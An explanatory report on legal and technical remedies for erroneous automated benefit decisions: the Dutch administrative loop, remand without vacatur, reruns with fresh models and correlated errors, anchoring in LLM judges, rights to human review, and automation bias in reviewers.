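*Administrative Loops and the 'Correction' of Contested Decisions Pending Judicial Review* (Condorelli, 2024) explains the dissatisfaction with annulment that led to the administrative loop. Annulment can do too little for the person who wins, because the authority may make much the same decision again. It can also cause too much disruption for other people. In 2007 a Dutch court annulled the decision to widen the A4 motorway at Leiderdorp because of faults in the air-quality research. Everyone involved agreed that the authority had to fix the research, but annulment delayed the road considerably, including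 for residents who expected to benefit from it. The bill's parliamentary papers also mention small disputes between one citizen and one agency, such as those over a disability benefit or a parking card.

The statute, published in the Dutch official gazette (Staatsblad, 2009), took effect in 2010. Under it, a court may let the authority repair a defect in the contested decision, unless this could disproportionately harm interested people who are not parties to the case. *Administrative loop*, a guide by the law firm Law & More, describes the steps. The court issues an interim ruling that names the defect and sets a deadline. The authority tells the court what it has done, the parties respond, and the court gives its final ruling.

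The bill's sponsors told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the loop would in some ways protect people better, because they would know their legal position sooner. A pending appeal automatically covers any new decision, so the person does not have to start another case. People who could not reasonably have been expected to take part earlier can still join.

One objection in the Tweede Kamer was that the bill set no limit on the number of loops, so an authority could in principle keep trying to repair the same decision indefinitely. Condorelli notes more basic concerns about due process, the separation of powers and the right to a fair trial. A court that tells an authority how to save its decision may seem to have taken the authority's side. Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down Flemish and federal versions of the loop up to three times, according to Bortels (2016)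 in *The Belgian Constitutional Court and the Administrative Loop*. One of its concerns was impartiality, because a judge who offered the loop revealed an expectation that the same decision would survive. Condorelli writes that similar measures also failed in Germany but have been quite successful in France and the Netherlands.

Dutch judges seem comfortable settling disputes as finally as possible. The Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak, the Council of State's judicial division, says this was already its practice before a 2013 law required courts to do it.

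In the averaged-income case, the loop would suit a dispute about the penalty alone. Suppose the debt were real, but nobody had checked whether the claimant misreported her income. The court could give the agency six weeks to make that finding or withdraw the penalty, and she could answer before the same judge. The danger is that the agency would look for evidence to rescue its decision instead of considering the question with an open mind. (Courts also limit how far an authority may defend an old decision with new reasons, a subject for a later section.)

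### Leaving an unlawful decision in force

American courts sometimes send a faulty decision back to the agency without cancelling it, which is called remand without vacatur. The leading case is *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The Commission charged its licence holders annual fees but exempted non-profit educational institutions, partly because they could not pass the cost on to customers. Allied-Signal, which processed uranium for nuclear fuel, said that foreign competition kept it from passing on the cost too, and the Commission did not adequately explain why the company should pay.

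The court considered how serious the fault was, and therefore how much doubt there was that the agency had chosen correctly. It also considered how much disruption it would cause by cancelling a decision that the agency might later restore. The Commission might well have been able to supply the missing explanation, and cancelling the rule would have forced it to refund fees that it probably could not collect again. The court therefore left the fees in place and told the Commission to reconsider.

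Critics argue that courts have no power to leave a flawed agency decision in force while the agency corrects it. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, provides that a court "shall" set aside arbitrary agency action, and Judge Raymond Randolph read that word as mandatory in *Checkosky v. SEC* (1994). Defenders answer that courts have long had discretion over remedies. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, accepted the practice as lawful in 2013.

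A more practical criticism is that an agency has little reason to hurry while its decision stays in force. In 2002 the same appeals court found that the Federal Communications Commission had not given a valid legal basis for its rules on payments between telephone companies for calls to internet providers. The court left the rules in force, and six years later the Commission still had not supplied a valid basis. In *In re Core Communications* (2008), the court ruled that the rules would lapse unless the Commission supplied one within about four months. The Dutch loop avoids much of this problem because the court sets a deadline at the start and keeps the case.

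European courts can do something similar by annulling a decision but delaying when the annulment takes effect or preserving some of the decision's effects. Condorelli stresses that these powers usually protect the public interest, even against the interests of the person who brought the case. For example, if a building already exists and the defect in its permit is minor, a Dutch court might preserve the unlawful permit's effects and order compensation for the challenger.

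The second *Allied-Signal* factor, the disruption that cancelling a decision would cause, will seldom matter much for a single automated decision. Cancelling one demand for 2,860 disrupts nothing, and leaving it in force could make the claimant pay money she doesn't owe. The factor can matter more when a court reviews the rule behind thousands of such demands. A later section covers remedies for AI errors on that scale.

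### Applying the tests to an automated decision

Judges in these legal systems consider similar questions but weigh them differently. The most common question is whether the error affected other findings. A judge usually has to infer this from the written reasons, but an agency with a reliable dependency graph can show it directly. If a language model made all its findings from the whole file at once, the graph does not help, and the asylum appeal is a better guide than *Begum*.

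Judges also consider whether somebody lost the chance of a fair hearing. UK tribunals normally respond with a new hearing, but in *Eurobolt* repeating one stage was enough. A program that never shows people the figures it derives about them can cause this unfairness in every case it handles. Inviting comments afterwards fixes the problem only if whoever receives them can act on them. The income checker cannot do this, so the agency would need a person to read the claimant's reply and change the result.

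Whether a tribunal should remake a decision or send it back depends partly on how much fact-finding remains. A tribunal could compare the payslips with 13 fortnights in a few minutes and then remake the decision. Deciding whether the claimant deliberately misreported her income could require witnesses and questions about what she understood, which is a stronger reason for sending the decision back.

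A claimant may also lose a level of appeal. AEB was entitled to a fair first decision and an ordinary appeal against it. The same reasoning could apply inside an agency. Suppose a program decides a claim without the payslips, and an internal reviewer is the first to consider them. If the agency treated that review as the claimant's appeal and allowed no further review of the facts, she would have had one proper chance instead of the two its procedure appeared to provide.

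## Sending the case to a fresh run or a different model

Tribunals sometimes send a case to a different judge. An agency that decides cases by machine can get a second decision within seconds, but it may come from the same model with the same instructions and case file. Whether the second decision corrects the error depends on what the agency changes between the two runs.

Running the income checker again would produce the same demand. If a language model decided the claimant's case instead and made the same averaging mistake, the agency could change any of four things before asking the model again.

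### What "fresh" can mean

| What the agency changes | Cause of error this can remove | When it would help the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| The random sample | An unlucky pick among several probable answers | The model usually relies on payslips but happened to average this time |
| The session | The influence of the earlier conversation | Something earlier in the conversation led the model to average |
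| The prompt | Wrong, vague or missing instructions | The instructions didn't explain when a wage counts |
| The model | A weakness of the first model | The first model tends to average and the second doesn't |

None of these changes corrects the file, so a false figure or a missing payslip carries over to the new run.

A model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer each time, as the tool-call experiment showed, so a new run helps only if the software samples tokens at random. Some errors also persist when the model tries again. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested 81 trivia questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered wrongly and still got wrong when asked again. Asking the original question in a fresh chat corrected none of the answers. Supplying the right answer corrected between 75% and 95% of them, depending on the wording.

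A new session matters more when the old one contains a failed attempt, which small models tend to copy. Verma (2026) measured this with small coding models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. The models wrote a near-identical program in 33% to 68% of retries when they could see the failed one, and in 2% to 14% when they couldn't. The smallest Qwen model eventually solved 74.9% of the tasks without seeing its failures and 68.8% when it could see them, but the difference was no longer significant for the largest.

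A model's judgment of one item can also affect how it judges later items in the same session. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model assessed many reviewers' comments on a scientific paper in one conversation. Once it judged that a reviewer might have read the wrong paper, it applied almost the same reasoning to every later comment from that reviewer. An agency that handles several claims in one session risks a similar effect.

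Changing the prompt can help a lot if the first one left something out. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026), a model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. Its first attempts succeeded in 19.3% of 700 scenes with the standard prompt and in 36.9% with a prompt that included short rules for the task, such as where to grasp an object. The second prompt also worded the request differently, so the rules may not account for the whole improvement.

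### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose two decision-makers each get 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, the second will repeat 10% of the first one's errors and correct the other 90%. If they tend to fail on the same cases, the second corrects fewer.

Let *p* be the error rate of each and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both fail on exactly the same cases. By definition:

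*ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p(1 − p))*

Solving for P(both wrong) and dividing by *p* gives the chance that a first error survives:

*P(second wrong, given first wrong) = p + ρ(1 − p)*

With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so 55% of first errors survive. (If a case has more than one possible wrong answer, the second decision-maker may replace one wrong answer with another.)

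Studies of language models as judges, which score or label other texts, give some idea of realistic correlations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.24 between different models. Two versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. At an error rate of 10%, about 32% of first errors would remain after a second judgment if the correlation were 0.24, and 42% to 45% would remain at the higher correlations. Changing the model therefore seems to help, but many errors would remain.

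A fresh decision can also replace a right decision with a wrong one, with probability *p(1 − ρ)*. In an example with 1,000 cases, the first decision-maker gets 100 wrong. If errors are independent, an equally accurate second decision-maker corrects 90 of these but gets 90 of the other 900 wrong. If the correlation is 0.5, it corrects 45 errors and introduces 45. Either way, 100 errors remain, so deciding every case again gains nothing overall. The gain comes from redeciding only the cases that somebody already has reason to think are wrong.

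Another option is to keep both decisions and investigate only the cases where they differ. If the errors were independent, this would flag 180 of the 1,000 cases and miss 10 in which both decisions are wrong (assuming only one possible wrong answer per case). If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would flag 90 and miss 55.

Adding more models has diminishing returns. A panel of *n* judges is equivalent to roughly *n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)* independent judges, where *ρ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

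The agency should also decide beforehand how many times to run the case, and record every run. If each run independently has a 10% chance of error, five runs will include at least one wrong answer 41% of the time. An official who could rerun the case until the model produced a debt would often get one.

### Whether a different model finds different errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested fresh sessions and different models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and several models then reviewed them. The table gives each reviewer's F1 score.

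| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, in the session in which it wrote the piece | 27.1% |
| Opus 4.6, reviewing a second time in that session | 21.7% |
| Opus 4.6, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model | 24.0% |

The fresh session's gain of 1.5 points was not statistically significant. The reviewer in the fresh session also didn't see the original request, so even a reliable gain could have come from that difference. GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly from Opus in a fresh session. Only repeating the review in the old session differed significantly from the fresh session, and it did worse.

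A second model helped more when Song combined the reviews. One fresh Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) that two fresh Opus reviews found. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

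Opus found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 and both missed 65, so the correlation between their misses was about 0.31. If the misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors.

These results are fairly weak evidence. Three runs of fresh Opus reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison of pairs uses the run with 56. Song excluded one run of Opus reviewing its own work because most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that created the data files. The remaining Opus records are transcriptions with no raw output to check them against.

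Models can share errors even when they work very differently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. They compared it with three language models on tasks such as rating essays and chatbot replies against written criteria, treating human ratings as the right answers. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets. Without access to Jev's answers, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50.3%. For a second model of Jev's type, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

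Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated how accurate the decisions would be if Jev decided the cases where its confidence was high and a language model decided the rest. The best such arrangement was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with a confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. It left Jev's high-confidence errors uncorrected, and the language models would have made most of the same errors.

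Some of these errors are debatable. Jev made 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, and the raters disagreed in 62 of those cases. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If an agency's rule is similarly incomplete, several models may misread it the same way, and rewriting the rule would help more than adding a model.

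Shared errors also make a second model less useful as a checker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. If both models average the claimant's income, the second will approve the debt.

### How an earlier result anchors the new decision

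In these comparisons, the models that repeated Jev's errors had not seen its answers. In practice, the case file often includes the earlier result, which can directly influence the new decision, an effect called anchoring.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured it with 20 short texts, including summaries, code reviews and stories. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more meant acceptance. The models saw one of three versions of the prompt:

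- One contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria.
- Another added that the text was a revision.
- The last also gave an attempt number and a previous score, which was really a random number below 4.

The researchers made 100 calls for every combination of model, text, prompt and four randomness settings, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations, and got 185,271 valid scores. Since the previous score was random, an independent judge should have ignored it. But seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores with the full version than with the plain one. The average drop ranged from 0.025 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.706 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. The eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear effect. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably reduce the drop, so drawing a new sample can't be relied on to correct anchoring.

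In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one story, the average score fell from 5.00 to about 4.36 when the prompt mentioned an earlier rejection. The drop was about the same whether the supposed previous score was 1.0 or 3.9, which suggests that being told of the rejection mattered more than how low that score was. But the full prompt also added the attempt number, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the score.

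Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on one summary, and neither reduced the total effect. A chain-of-thought instruction, which makes the model work through the criteria before scoring, increased the drop from 0.43 points to 0.63. With a warning to disregard earlier scores, the drop was 0.46.

The industry test is closer to an agency's situation. A company had used a small model to label 441 messages as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. Humans judged 222 of the labels wrong and 219 right. GPT-4.1 then labelled the messages again, with or without seeing an earlier label. The label it saw was always wrong. It was the small model's own label for the 222 mislabelled messages, and one the researchers made up for the other 219.

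| Instructions to GPT-4.1 | Wrong labels corrected, earlier label hidden | Wrong labels corrected, earlier label shown | Accuracy on the other 219, no label shown | Accuracy on the other 219, wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.62% | 11.26% | 76.26% | 68.49% |
| Chain-of-thought | 36.94% | 22.52% | 68.04% | 62.56% |
| Warning | 29.73% | 22.52% | 74.43% | 74.43% |

With standard instructions, showing the earlier label cut the number of corrections from 48 to 25. The warning helped more here than it had with scores. With it, a made-up wrong label no longer reduced accuracy on the 219 messages, although the margin of error was about five points either way. On the 222, the warning doubled the share corrected when the label was shown, but hiding the label was still better.

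Even with the label hidden, GPT-4.1 failed to correct nearly four in five errors. It also mislabelled 52 of the 219 messages the first model had got right, so relabelling everything would have left four more errors than before. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.55 between the two models' errors. The test covers one company's messages and an older model, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere.

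### Passing on the directions without the outcome

A reviewer who sends a case back wants the new decision-maker to avoid the old mistake without leaning towards the old result, but these aims conflict. If the agency hides everything about the first decision, the new model may repeat the mistake, for example by averaging the claimant's income. If the agency sends the complete file with the reviewer's criticism, the model learns about the mistake but also sees the old result, which may influence its decision.

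*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) measured how much a model's earlier answer interferes with a correction. Qwen3.5-27B answered multiple-choice questions that it got right only some of the time. When its first answer was wrong, it received a one-sentence note giving the correct answer. The model then corrected 80.2% of its wrong answers when it couldn't see its earlier reasoning, but only 23.3% when it could. When the note included an explanation, these figures rose to 95.0% and 71.4%. A reviewer who can't hide the first decision should therefore at least explain the correction.

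Hiding the first answer also makes the model more likely to be misled by bad directions. A note with a wrong answer turned 27.6% of right answers into wrong ones when the model couldn't see its earlier reasoning, compared with 1.9% when it could. On easier questions, wrong notes did more damage when they were attributed to a professor or the session's organiser than to another participant. A reviewer's directions carry similar authority, so somebody should check them before the agency sends them to a model that can't see its earlier reasoning.

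Several experiments have tested giving a model directions for a retry without showing it the earlier attempt. In their main test, Aphale and Singh took 252 failed robot programs and let the model try up to five more times. For some retries, a simple program chose short instructions based on the type of failure, such as "MUST grasp the object before lifting", and the model received these but not the failed program. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, did something similar with mathematical proofs, using the proof checker's error message about the failed proof as the directions.

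| Experiment | New attempt only | Directions, first attempt hidden | Directions, first attempt shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni: wrong answers corrected, directions with an explanation | 21.4% | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Aphale and Singh: failed robot tasks completed | 68.3% | 85.3% | 21.4% |
| Li and Li: theorems proved by Qwen3.6-27B | 45 of 167 | 41 of 167 | 40 of 167 |
| Li and Li: theorems proved by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 34 of 137 | 30 of 137 | 12 of 137 |

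Directions without the first attempt worked best in two of the experiments, but in the proofs they worked no better than trying again. The content of the directions probably explains the difference. Ni's notes gave the answer and the reasons for it. The robot instructions were rules for the task, and they worked equally well when the researchers took them from a different type of failure. An error message describes a fault in a particular proof, so it helps little when the model can't see that proof. When the model couldn't see the failed proof, error messages from other theorems worked about as well as the right ones.

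In the benefit claimant's case, "Count a wage only in the fortnight in which the employer paid it" would make sense to any decision-maker, while "step 3 wrongly divides by 26" would be a poor direction to a model that has never seen step 3. But a good rule can do harm in the wrong case. One of the robot instructions told the model to grasp objects at the centre, and success fell from 97.5% to 82.5% when the task required a grip on the rim.

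The robot experiment probably exaggerates the harm of showing the first attempt, because the researchers also told the model to edit the failed program instead of writing a new one. A study of real software bugs, *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), found no evidence that a written lesson works better than the full transcript of the failed attempt. With the stronger of its two models, the lesson did 3.5 points worse, with an uncertainty range from 14 points worse to 8 points better.

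The new decision-maker also needs the original evidence. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models that could recheck the source material corrected nearly all arithmetic errors and 76% to 82% of logic errors, even when the feedback was only that something was wrong. In a small test, they still reached the right value when the feedback blamed a correct part. Models that had only an incomplete summary usually repeated the wrong value or declined to answer.

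An agency could combine these findings by giving the new model the tax record, the payslips, the record of past payments, the rule on when a wage counts, and any preserved findings. It would leave out the fortnightly figure of 1,000, the debt, the penalty, the notice and the first model's reasoning. The omitted items would stay in the agency's records, and an ordinary program could compare the two decisions afterwards. The claimant's appeal letter probably mentions the 2,860, so somebody would have to remove the figure or extract her evidence from the letter.

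Hiding the earlier outcome would matter less for determining her income, which has only one right answer, than for deciding whether somebody misreported their income. The evidence of misreporting may support either view, and an earlier finding of dishonesty could sway the new decision.

The experiments on passing directions without the first attempt used quiz questions, robot programs, proofs and software, not decisions about people's entitlements. An agency could run its own test on old cases for which a tribunal has since established the right result. It would give a new model each case four times, with the directions alone, the first outcome alone, both, and neither, and count the errors corrected and introduced under each condition.

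## Sending the case to a human reviewer

A human reviewer can do things that a second model often can't, such as phoning the benefit claimant, asking when she worked, accepting her payslips by post, and overruling the income checker's figure of 1,000 a fortnight. Several laws now give people a right to this kind of review. But a reviewer may also approve the debt after only a glance at the screen, and many people who receive a wrong decision never ask for a review.

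### Who has a right to a human reviewer

| Law | Who can use it | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) (EU) | People subject to a significant decision made solely by machine, for a contract or with their consent | Human intervention, and a chance to give their view and contest the decision | In force since May 2018 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | People subject to a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | The same, plus information about the decision | These provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 |
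| Digital Services Act, Article 20 (EU) | Users whose posts or accounts a platform has restricted, and people whose reports it rejected | A free complaint process under qualified staff, who may not rely solely on automated means | In force since February 2024, with exemptions for small platforms |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Nobody directly, because it is a duty on the system's provider | A design that lets people oversee, override and stop the system | Applies to uses such as benefits and credit from 2 December 2027 |

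The GDPR in effect prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. Article 22(3) gives the person a right to human review in the first two cases. In the third, the authorising law must contain its own safeguards, so a claimant disputing a decision by an EU country's benefit agency would have to look for that right in the benefits legislation.

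The GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing used to leave a gap. A credit agency could argue that it only calculated a score, while the lender could argue that its own employee made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused somebody a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

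The test in the UK act is instead whether a person was meaningfully involved. An official who approves a debt four seconds after the program calculates it probably was not meaningfully involved. The act also relaxed the old restrictions. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they offer the safeguards, but tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

A right to a human reviewer does little good if the reviewer can't change the result. Under guidance from the European data protection authorities, the reviewer should have the authority and ability to change it, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything new from the person affected. An employee who could only rerun the income checker would not meet this standard. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers must also be able to interpret the output and stay aware of their tendency to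 rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text was no longer structured as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An April note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise text that keeps that structure and clarifies that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

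The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position probably follows the April approach to Article 22, since Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not include the article in its summary of the main changes. Talks with the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has its own position, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a 24 November update from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. The current Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament agree.

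### Four ways to remake the decision

Article 22(3) doesn't specify how an organisation should make the new decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets out four possibilities.

| Who makes the new decision | In the income case | Does Article 22(3) cover the new decision? |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | An official calculates her income from the payslips | No |
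| A person who considers the algorithm's result | An official weighs the payslips against the program's 1,000 | No |
| The algorithm, after a person has checked the data and processing | An official enters the payslip figures and the program recalculates | Yes |
| The algorithm alone | The agency reruns the program | Yes |

The first two decisions lose the safeguards because they no longer come solely from a machine. A person who asks for human review can therefore have fewer rights against the reviewer's decision than against the program's. For example, if the official misread a payslip, the claimant could not use Article 22(3) to demand another reviewer, though she might still have an ordinary appeal.

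The fourth possibility, which involves no human, seems odd given the right to human intervention. It is available only if the three safeguards (human intervention, giving one's view and contesting the decision) are separate rights that a person can use one at a time. Wachter and colleagues consider this perhaps the most sensible reading, because someone may want to speak to a person without challenging the decision. If the safeguards are instead a single right, some human involvement is probably necessary.

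The later *SCHUFA* judgment may have changed the answer in the second row. If the official draws strongly on the program's figure, the program's calculation might count as the decision, and the safeguards would apply to it. But the case concerned a score that one company sent to another, so the reasoning may not extend to a reviewer inside the same agency.

The choice also affects which errors remain. An official who starts from the program's result can be anchored by the 1,000, but working from the payslips alone prevents this. The third method avoids arithmetic mistakes, but it wouldn't work with the income checker, which can't accept fortnightly figures.

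### Whether reviewers notice the error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, explain that it can cause errors of commission and omission. An official might approve the claimant's debt because the program calculated it, or never ask whether she misreported her income because the program imposed the penalty without prompting anyone to check.

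A 2012 review of 74 papers, which Kazim and Tomlinson cite, found automation bias in many fields, including aviation and healthcare. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%.

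Training reviewers may not stop them from accepting an automated system's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Their accuracy averaged 84.9% with the model's original advice and 73.3% when the researchers had planted errors in the advice for half of the cases. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

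In public administration, however, three Dutch experiments did not find that people follow an algorithm more than a human expert. Kazim and Tomlinson describe the experiments, in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had a total of 2,854 participants decide whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each participant saw a written evaluation and a numerical prediction of the teacher's performance, which some believed came from an algorithm and others from a person. In the third experiment, civil servants followed the algorithm less than the human expert. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm to flag benefit claimants, partly by nationality, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the news coverage had made officials wary.

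These results show only that attributing the number to a computer gave it no extra weight. The participants may still have given it some weight, and an official who trusts any figure presented confidently can still approve a false debt.

In the second Dutch experiment, participants also relied on a low score more when the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name. Because of this pattern, called selective adherence, a reviewer may correct the machine's errors for some groups but not for others. Kazim and Tomlinson mention a related finding from Kentucky, where judges who received algorithmic recommendations on bail were more likely to override a recommendation and impose harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white.

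People also rely on a computer more when they have many tasks, when the task is complex, or when the output is difficult to check. Having too little to do may have the same effect, because people stop paying attention. An official who has to approve hundreds of debts a day, and would need to request payslips to check each one, would find it hard to notice the averaging.

Telling reviewers why a system makes mistakes may lead them to rely on it too much. In a 2003 study that Kazim and Tomlinson cite, people who saw an automated aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust, but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. An agency that explains the averaging fault to its officials should therefore also give them a way to check each figure, such as a screen that shows it next to the payslips.

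Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 of these policies. It finds that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. If the claimant's debt turned out to be false, the agency could blame the official who approved it instead of the people who chose averaging. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve it.

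One answer to Green, which is true of the individual case, is that a weak reviewer is still better than none because somebody at least has the power to cancel the debt. It is a less persuasive reason for adopting the system, since the agency may have accepted a worse program expecting reviewers to catch its errors.

### Reviewing decisions before they take effect

An agency can have experienced staff check some decisions before anyone receives them, instead of waiting for complaints, and it can use software to choose which ones. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of its SNAP benefit costs if its overpayments and underpayments together reach 6% of the benefits it issues.

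The study, from November 2026, is a computer simulation. Chohlas-Wood took government records of errors that auditors had already found and calculated how many of those errors each of three kinds of review would correct under assumed success rates. No real reviewers took part, and no AI system read any files.

| | Risk scores | AI flags | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer receives | Cases with a high predicted chance of error | Specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match a payslip | Flags first, then risky cases without flags |
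| Assumed time | 10 minutes for each part of a case | 5 minutes for each flag | As for each method |
| Assumed chance of correcting an error | 50% | 80% | As for each method |
| Jurisdictions brought below 6%, out of 27 | 25 | 19 | 26 |

In the 25 jurisdictions where both methods reached the target, review with risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. AI flags alone did worst because the simulated AI could find only errors visible in the case file, such as a wage that didn't match a payslip. It couldn't detect a job the applicant had never mentioned.

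Much of the cost difference comes from the assumptions. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag checks 12 an hour. Chohlas-Wood assumes that 80% of flags are right and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged, which gives 12 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 7.7 corrections an hour. A reviewer with only risk scores makes six checks an hour. If one in five checks covered an error and the reviewer corrected half of those errors, that would give 6 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.6 corrections an hour. Chohlas-Wood varied assumptions such as review times and success rates, and the combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions. But the ranking depends on whether an AI system can produce flags this accurate, which nobody has established.

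The simulation also leaves out automation bias. Its reviewers sometimes miss a real error, but a false flag only wastes their time. A real reviewer might accept the false flag and cut a family's food assistance. In the combined method, reviewers also check only the flags in a case, so they would make an omission error if something else were wrong. This is one reason Washington, D.C. narrowly missed the target. Review removed 55% of the error there, but it needed to remove about 57%.

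A real programme of this type had disappointing results. For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, randomly selected 5% of its judges' draft decisions for quality review. A team of lawyers read each selected draft and, if they found a legal error, wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the Board issued the decision. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) evaluated the programme using records of almost 600,000 cases. Because the selection was random, any consistent difference between reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have come from the review.

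Ho and colleagues found that quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals had no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed reviewed decisions about as often as unreviewed ones, and the appeal court overturned them about as often. The likely cause was a conflict between the programme's two aims. Reviewers were supposed to find errors, but the Board also used their findings to report how accurate its decisions were, so each error they recorded lowered its score. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the reporting aim worked against finding errors.

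People had written these decisions, so automation bias can't explain the result. An agency that appoints reviewers for its income checker could create the same conflict if it judged the program, or the managers who bought it, by how rarely the reviewers objected. The agency could avoid this by having a separate team measure accuracy.

### What a high reversal rate leaves out

Agencies often report how many appeals succeed. A high figure does not on its own establish that the review process works well or that the original decisions are poor, though it may suggest either.

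In an invented example, a program makes 10,000 decisions, and 800 of them are wrong. A quarter of the people who receive a wrong decision appeal. So do 2% of the people who receive a right one, because they mistakenly believe they deserved a better result. Human reviewers reverse 70% of the wrong decisions they see and 5% of the right ones.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
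| Made by the program | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Appealed | 200 | 184 | 384 |
| Reversed | 140 | 9 | 149 |

About 39% of appeals succeed (149 of 384), but the reviewers correct only 17.5% of the errors (140 of 800). Of the 660 errors that remain, 600 affect people who never appealed and 60 affect people who appealed and lost. The reviewers also add 9 new errors, so 669 decisions are wrong after review.

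The share of errors corrected is the product of two rates:

*share corrected = share of wronged people who appeal × share of wrong decisions that reviewers reverse*

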